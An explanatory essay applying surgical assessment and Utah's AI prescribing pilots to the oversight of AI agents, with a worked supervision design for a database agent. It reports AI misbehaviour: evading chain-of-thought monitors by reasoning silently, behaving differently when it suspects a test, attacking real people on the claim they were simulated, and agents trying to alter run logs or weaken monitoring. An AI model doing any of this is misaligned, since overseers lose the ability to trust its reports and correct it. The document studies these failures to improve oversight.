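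The review *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found 13 studies of AI systems among 60 studies of tools for assessing gallbladder surgery. The AI systems did well on data like those their developers had used, but researchers had rarely tested them elsewhere. Only three had run during a live operation. None of the 60 studies, whether of human or automatic assessment, examined whether using the tool improved patients' results or safety.

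General-purpose models do much worse than specialised ones. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 models, none of them among the most capable now available. In judging whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety, the best model had a kappa of only 0.08. For general skill, the best had 0.14. (Zero means agreement no better than chance.)

The models failed in two ways. Some always gave the most common score, which was right 71% of the time but didn't distinguish one operation from another. Others, including GPT-4o mini, often gave credit for safety steps that the surgeon had not achieved. The second failure is more dangerous, because an assessor that can't follow the work may approve it instead of reporting that it can't judge it.

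Zhang and colleagues then let models search surgical textbooks, guidelines, case records and tutorial videos. This mainly helped the models recognise what was in the picture, but expert-style assessment remained difficult. Similarly, a database manual would help an engineer identify each of the agent's commands, but might not help them judge whether the whole plan was safe.

### When the overseer knows less than the agent

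Unlike an OSATS examiner, an agent's overseer may be less skilled than the performer, and so may be unable to tell a good but unfamiliar move from a bad one that the agent has concealed.

For example, an inexperienced engineer might see no difference between the database agent that locked and kept the old server and the one that took no precautions, because neither ran a backup command. If a third agent ran what looked like a backup but copied nothing useful, the engineer might prefer it to both.

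SAIS flagged a harmless camera movement that lasted 60 seconds, when the average was one second. The researchers watched the video and found that the surgeon had taken the camera out of the patient, inspected it and put it back. They could quickly explain the flag because they understood what they were seeing. An overseer who doesn't understand an agent's unusual command can't tell in this way whether it is harmless.

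The problem can get worse even if the agent becomes no more dangerous. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, five of which contain a harmful step that the overseer doesn't recognise. A more capable agent does the same number of harmful things but also uses many more good methods that are new to the overseer. When a step is unfamiliar, the overseer guesses correctly whether it is harmful 70% of the time:

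| | Less capable agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with an unfamiliar step | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful jobs among them | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful jobs the overseer flags | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Harmless jobs the overseer flags | 28.5 | 118.5 |
| Share of flagged jobs that are harmful | 11% | 3% |

When 97% of the flags are false alarms, the overseer may stop taking them seriously. The overseer could instead forbid every unfamiliar step, but the company would lose much of the benefit of a more capable agent. This rule would also block steps like the AlphaGo move that top players took for a blunder.

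A company could use another AI system as the overseer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another. A monitor as capable as the agent is more likely to understand what it reads. But two similar models may share blind spots, as the judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did, so a monitor that understands the agent better may be less independent of it.

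### Reasoning that agents don't write down

An overseer who can't follow an action can look for an explanation in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If the agent wrote "I'll lock the old server so that we can go back to it", even an inexperienced engineer would have something to check. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

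There are now signs that it is shrinking. AISI has been testing how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

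These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model thinks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a separate group, gives a similar but less precise estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. So many of these were easy for Astra that the true value could be between eight minutes and an hour. Based on data up to April 2026, the group had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

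Even six minutes is more than enough for the database agent. Deciding to skip a backup takes hardly any thought, so the absence of that decision from the written reasoning was never good evidence that the agent hadn't considered it. The new results matter more for complicated plans, which earlier models probably couldn't have worked out without writing something down.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can do this when instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

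*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examines what affects the same two abilities, measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

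The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. If so, monitoring would get harder even if developers avoided the kind of penalty that taught Baker and colleagues' model to stop revealing its intentions.

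AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

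Visible reasoning can also be misleading. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake.

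### Tests that the agent recognises

A performer who knows about the assessor may behave differently. In AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

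Surgeons also know when they are being filmed. Filming probably can't improve a surgeon's skill, but it may make a careless surgeon take more care for an hour. Observed work is therefore better evidence of what a performer can do than of what they usually do. For an agent that moves databases, the usual behaviour matters more, because nearly any capable agent can make a backup if it thinks someone will check.

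This weakens the evidence from tests that an agent passes. Suppose an agent makes a backup in all 300 test runs but considers whether it is being tested in 96% of them. That leaves 12 runs in which it showed no sign of suspicion. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only those 12 show how it acts when it isn't suspicious. An agent that skipped the backup 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making one in all 12 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). If all 300 runs could be counted, the same calculation would give a skip rate of 1%.

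That is close to the worst case. An agent may wonder whether it is being tested and decide it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. But an agent that can reason without writing its thoughts down may suspect a test in the remaining runs too.

Suspicion also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a developer may be tempted to excuse an agent that thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. They also found similar problems in models from other companies.

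### Results that anyone can check

Supporters of outcome-based oversight have a good answer to much of this. People can sometimes check a result without being able to follow how anyone reached it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right without seeing the reasoning behind it. A machine-checked proof has the same advantage on a much larger scale.

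The company with the database can also test whether it can recover its data, even if nobody there understands any of the commands the agent ran. Similarly, a patient doesn't need to know how the surgeon repaired a shoulder to tell whether they can lift it without pain.

This works best for confirming that something good is present, and it is much harder to confirm that nothing bad is. To be sure that the agent left no unprotected copy of the customers' data, the company would have to look everywhere the agent could have put one. AISI warns that cheating could mislead users on tasks where success is hard to verify, and that more capable models could find ways to cheat that nobody foresaw.

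### Actions that remain on record

Supporters of process-based oversight can reply that an agent's actions remain on record even when its reasoning doesn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines how monitorable a system is by what people can learn from its actions, outputs and other evidence, as well as its reasoning. The company looking for stray copies of its data could search the log for every command that copied a file, which is far quicker than searching every disk.

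Surgery supports this reply up to a point. An agent's written reasoning is rather like a surgeon's dictated report, since both are the performer's own account. The log of the agent's actions is more like a video of the operation. Mascagni and colleagues value video partly because it is recorded automatically during the operation, whatever the surgeon later writes.

The comparison holds only if the agent can't edit its own log. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes tried to alter records of their runs or weaken the monitoring of its internal work. The agents' reasoning remained visible in those cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with it. A company would still be wise to keep the log on a system the agent has no permission to change.

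AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Skipping a backup takes almost no reasoning, but it is hard to hide in a complete log because the backup command would be missing. The overseer still needs enough expertise to recognise a safe alternative to a backup, such as keeping the old server.

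## Combining the three and loosening supervision in stages

A program can search the database agent's log for a backup command, but an engineer has to judge whether a locked old server would do instead, and only trying to restore the data proves that either copy works. People who assess doctors have similarly come to think that no single measure should decide how far to trust someone. The American Board of Surgery (2023), which certifies general surgeons in the United States, advises training programmes to keep using other assessments alongside its newest one, particularly for abilities that are hard to observe in daily work.

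A company can combine the measures by using each for the purpose it suits best, but it first has to know where each is likely to fail. Averaging them instead could hide a missing backup.

### Four links from a performance to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, worked out a way to find the weak points. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain it for medical teachers. An assessor watches a performance and records a score. People then take the score as a sign of how the performer would do on other cases, and of how they would do in real work, and finally they base a decision on it. Each of these links can break while the others hold:

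| Link | Question about the database agent | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | Does the engineer's verdict capture what mattered in the run? | Trained engineers who notice faults that someone has planted |
| From score to other cases | Would the agent score as well with other databases and other engineers? | A varied set of moves, and similar verdicts from different engineers |
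| From test to real work | Is the agent as careful with live data as in rehearsals? | Live runs that match the rehearsals |
| From score to decision | Does letting agents with this score work alone turn out well? | Losses, delays and hours saved after the decision |

Strong evidence for one link can't make up for a lack of it elsewhere. Cook and Hatala give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. The test fails at the last link, which is also the link that has had the least attention in surgery. Hardly any researchers have checked whether patients do better when hospitals act on the scores.

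Cook and Hatala recommend starting from the decision, listing every assumption behind it, and testing the most doubtful one first. If a company wants its agent to move customers' databases without approval, the most doubtful assumption is probably that the agent takes as much care when nobody seems to be watching. Paying a fifth engineer to score the same rehearsals would add evidence for an assumption that was already fairly well supported.

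Giving an agent more freedom also requires more evidence. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels, from tools that only explain things to agents that prepare actions under supervision. Each level has the unsolved problems of the levels below it, plus new ones of its own.

### Entrustment in surgical training

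Entrustment means deciding how much supervision a performer still needs for a given task. Surgeons have always made these decisions informally when letting a trainee take over part of an operation. The American Board of Surgery now collects them through entrustable professional activities, or EPAs, which its *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* defines as units of a physician's work that someone can directly observe. General surgery has 18, such as managing a patient with gallbladder disease.

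After working with a resident, a supervisor fills in a short "microassessment" for one activity and one phase of care, such as the operation itself. The supervisor chooses one of four levels. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for the database agent:

| Level | Meaning for a resident | Equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited participation | Works only on replicas |
| 2 | Direct supervision | Works on live data, but an engineer approves the switch to the new server |
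| 3 | Indirect supervision | Works alone, and an engineer reads every run afterwards |
| 4 | Practice ready | Works alone, and an engineer reads a sample |

When a resident scores 4 out of 5 for instrument handling, someone else still has to decide what the resident may do next. An entrustment level includes that decision in the rating, which suits Kane's last link. But the rating then also depends on the supervisor's temperament, since a nervous surgeon may stay in the room when a relaxed one would leave the same resident alone.

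The American Board of Surgery has not yet decided what level a resident must reach. According to its *EPAs for General Surgery*, residents who apply for the Board's qualifying exam in 2028 must submit a profile of their assessments, and from 2029 the profile must include at least one microassessment for every activity and phase. The Board will start setting standards in February 2027, and any required numbers and levels would apply from 2030 at the earliest.

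The American Board of Surgery has also tried video as an addition to certification. Its announcement, *ABS to Explore Video-Based Assessment in Pilot Program Launching June 2021*, set a target of at least 150 certified surgeons for each of three commercial platforms. *An American Board of Surgery Pilot of Video Assessment* (2023) describes how participants rated other surgeons' videos, had their own rated, and then gave the Board their opinions of the process. Only 4,853 of the 25,715 surgeons surveyed before the pilot replied. A pilot with volunteers can show whether video assessment is practical, but the surgeons a certifying board most needs to assess may be the least likely to volunteer.

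### How good are entrustment decisions?

The largest set of ratings comes from the Board's own platform. Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Independence*, analysed 186,242 microassessments of 9,966 residents from the first two years. They looked for the year of training in which more than half of the residents averaged at least level 3 during operations:

| Condition treated | Year of training | Residents averaging level 3 or higher |
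|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue infection | Second | 57% |
| Gallbladder disease | Third | 53% |
| Appendicitis | Third | 65% |
| Inguinal hernia | Fourth | 81% |
| Colon disease | Fourth | 82% |

Residents earned trust at different speeds for different operations, which is a good reason to entrust one task at a time. The rise in ratings from year to year is weaker evidence that the ratings measure skill, because supervisors usually know how senior a resident is and may expect a fourth-year to perform better. The data are also limited, with about 19 microassessments per resident, only about six of which covered operations.

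In a much smaller study, *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues (2022) filmed 23 people putting a breathing tube into a model of a newborn baby. Four specialists scored each video with all three kinds of form: a checklist, a global rating and a five-level entrustment scale. Scores on the yes/no checklist correlated at 0.85 with the global rating and 0.87 with the entrustment level.

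The same specialists filled in all three forms, so a halo effect could explain part of those correlations. Kappa between the specialists was 0.64 for the yes/no checklist and 0.58 for a version that allowed partial credit, but neither figure measures their agreement about entrustment. People whom the specialists considered ready to supervise others averaged only 14.2 out of 18 on the checklist. Either the specialists were too trusting, or several of the items weren't essential. The most experienced people, with at least 100 successful intubations, also scored lower than those with 30 to 100.

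The most important unanswered question is whether patients of residents who reach level 4 do better than patients of residents who just miss it. The closest evidence, on whether training ratings predict a surgeon's later complications, is mixed.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has applied a staged scheme to an AI system. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. The system works from structured clinical data and photographs of the face, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

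*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription before it goes out for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) says the second stage itself covers 500 patients, so weekly sampling would begin after 600.

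The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the rules for pilots of this kind, and it describes less frequent reviews in the later stages than press coverage does. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, a system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that makes the system refuse or refer a patient who, for example, is pregnant or has severe acne. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe adverse event at any point pauses automatic prescribing and restores full review.

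Loosening supervision in stages also makes a pilot easier to defend politically. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request, partly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't answer doubts about the later ones.

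### What 100 and 500 patients can reveal

The first stage can detect common problems. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. At a true agreement rate of 92%, the chance is 18%. A system with a true rate of 97% would fail about 8% of the time through bad luck.

Rare harm is much harder to find. The table assumes that the reviewing physicians recognise every harmful prescription:

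| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

By the 3/n rule, 500 cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can stop the heart. Utah asks for more in another pilot, where AI from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 cases and then 99% over the next 1,000.

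The rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger one, a system that misses a fifth of hard stops still has a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). Testers could easily fix this by adding invented patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

Agreement is an imperfect measure because it counts all disagreements equally. If one prescription in 100 were dangerous and four were debatable, the AI would still score 95%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that physicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with that system as often as with one another. If physicians agree with one another only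 91% of the time, a system as good as a physician would usually fail a 95% threshold. On the other hand, a physician who sees the AI's answer first may go along with it, so some reviewers should write down their own decision before seeing the AI's.

Sampling in the last stage is slow to reveal a small problem. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20. If 1% are harmful, physicians need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding one, and by then patients will have received about 30. If the rate jumped to 5%, they would have a 64% chance of finding one in the first week and an 87% chance within two. None of these reviews shows whether patients' acne improved, which would require asking them weeks later.

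### A design for the database agent

The following example shows how a company might combine the three measures if its agent moves 1,000 databases a month. The rates and times are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

**Mandatory steps.** A program outside the agent's control blocks the switch to the new server until the program has restored the data from a separate copy and compared the result with the original. It also prevents the agent from deleting the old server for 30 days. The agent may use any method to make the copy, so a locked old server would pass. Suppose the agent fails to make a usable copy in 2% of moves, or 20 a month, and the program blocks 19 of them. It also blocks ten safe moves, perhaps because a very large copy takes too long to restore. An engineer reviews all 29 blocked moves.

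**Overall review.** Engineers read 50 complete runs a month without knowing how the moves turned out, and judge whether each run was careful or careless. The company picks the runs at random after they finish, so the agent can't single out the ones that will be read. Suppose 3% of runs are careless in some way that the mandatory steps don't cover, and an engineer recognises 70% of these. The chance of finding at least one careless run is then 65% in a month and 96% in three months.

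The 70% matters, so the company should measure it by mixing in a few runs with planted faults. Gin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *"Crash Test Dummies" for AI-Enabled Clinical Assessment*, tested AI assessors in a similar way before using them with real students. They created 40 simulated medical students with chosen strengths and weaknesses, and the assessors' scores correlated with those built-in abilities. The assessors were also consistent with one another, but this is less impressive because they were copies of one model.

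**Results over time.** The company tracks failed moves, lost records and complaints for 30 days, adjusts for the size and age of each database, and plots the results on a cumulative sum chart. This will reveal slow or unreliable work, but hardly ever a missing backup, because that affects the results only if a disk fails during the move, which is rare.

The monthly workload would be:

| Task | Amount | Hours |
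|---|---|---|
| Looking at blocked moves | 29 at 15 minutes | 7.25 |
| Reading the random sample | 50 at 45 minutes | 37.5 |
| Second opinions on part of the sample | 10 at 45 minutes | 7.5 |
| Reading runs with planted faults | 5 at 45 minutes | 3.75 |
| Investigating failed moves | 10 at 60 minutes | 10 |
| Total | | 66 |

Reading all 1,000 trajectories would take 750 hours.

A new agent shouldn't start with this much freedom. It could first do 300 rehearsals on replicas, some with deliberate disk failures. It would then make 100 moves on live data, with an engineer reading each run and approving each switch. It would make the following 300 alone, and an engineer would read every run the next day. Reading the runs from these two live stages would take 300 hours. If the engineers recognise 70% of dangerous runs and find none in the 400 live moves, the true rate could still be about 1.1%,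 or 3 / (0.7 × 400).

The company should also loosen supervision separately for each kind of database. Utah made a similar change to the Doctronic pilot, which used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own.

### When to tighten supervision

The company should write its rules for tightening before the agent starts work, while nobody yet depends on it:

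- If a move gets past the mandatory steps without a usable copy, all moves of that kind go back to needing approval.
- If engineers find three or more careless runs in a month's sample, they read another 100. If five or more of those are careless, they go back to reading every run.
- If the chart of results crosses its limit, engineers investigate the failures before the agent takes on harder jobs.
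- If engineers notice fewer than 10 of the last 20 planted faults, the company stops relying on their reviews until it has found out why.
- If the model, its tools or its permissions change, the agent goes back to an earlier stage.

The second rule uses two samples to keep false alarms rare. At the assumed 3% rate of careless runs, engineers would find three or more in about 9% of months, but both samples would exceed their limits in only about 0.5% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, there would be a 58% chance of returning to full reading in the first month and an 82% chance of doing so within two months.

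The first rule has a flaw. The program misses about one unprotected move a month, but engineers read only 5% of runs and recognise 70% of the dangerous ones they read, so they would notice a missed move only about once every 29 months. Engineers should therefore test the program by giving it hundreds of defective copies, such as an empty folder or a backup with one table missing. A computer can run these tests overnight.

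Supervision should tighten automatically, but loosening it should require a decision by someone who doesn't gain from the agent's output. Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a person. The database agent likewise shouldn't lose marks for stopping to ask an engineer.

### What may feed training

Training an agent on a measure can destroy the measure's value as a check, so the company needs to hide some measures from the developers who train the agent. Leaked tests can also mislead. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that medical AI systems can look better than they are because the test questions were in their training data.

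| Measure | Use it in training? | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of mandatory steps, in rehearsals | Yes | A stricter restore test that the agent has never faced |
| Results of rehearsals | Yes | Some kinds of database and some kinds of failure |
| Engineers' verdicts on live runs | No | All of them |
| Flags raised by monitoring the agent's reasoning | No | All of them |
| Results of live moves | No | All of them |

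Holding back the engineers' verdicts means training without what is probably the company's best description of good work. The company could compromise by having other engineers rate rehearsals for use in training and keeping the verdicts on live runs separate.

Developers can also leak a measure without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose they build 20 versions, each with a 90% chance of a careful run, and choose the one that does best on 50 held-out runs. The winner will score about 97% on average, just by luck. The developers should test it again on fresh runs and rely on the second score. If a held-out test reveals a fault, they may fix the cause, but they should then treat that test as training material and write a new one.

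### Is it worth the cost?

If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the routine work comes to $6,600 a month, or $6.60 per move. Most companies would pay that to protect their customers' data. But the design suits large numbers of similar jobs. A company with 20 moves a month would learn little from a 5% sample, which is one run. It could read all 20 in 15 hours, but that might use up much of the time the agent saves.

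A model judge could reduce the cost by reading every run and passing the suspicious ones to an engineer. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where people would review only the cases in which it is unclear whether a system will be right. The company should still have engineers read some runs chosen at random, because otherwise it would never learn what the judge had missed.

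### When the model changes

The hardest objection is that the agent doing the work next month may not be the one that earned the company's trust. A surgeon who reached level 4 in June is much the same in July, but a new model version can be more like a new trainee with the same name. Cook and Hatala say that, strictly, evidence about an assessment holds only for the purpose, setting and group of people it came from.

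Discussing the Doctronic pilot, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with much less scrutiny than the original got, TechTarget reports. For the acne pilot, Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal. That should prevent a company from quietly adding new drugs, but the company might regard a new model as an ordinary software update. Such agreements would be safer if they named the exact model version and required notice before it changes.

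The old version's clean record, however long, doesn't carry over to the new one, but some of the other evidence does. The engineers are still as good at spotting planted faults in the kinds of run they have seen before. The program that checks for a usable copy still catches honest mistakes, though a cleverer agent might find a way to fool it.

Repeating both live stages for each version would take 300 hours, more than four months of routine review, and some companies change models several times a year. A company could shorten the stages to 200 moves if the new version did at least as well as the old one in the same rehearsals. That would halve the reading, but a clean record would then rule out only rates of dangerous runs above about 2.1%, twice the earlier limit. The company could also keep the model it has already tested until a new one is good enough to justify the reading.
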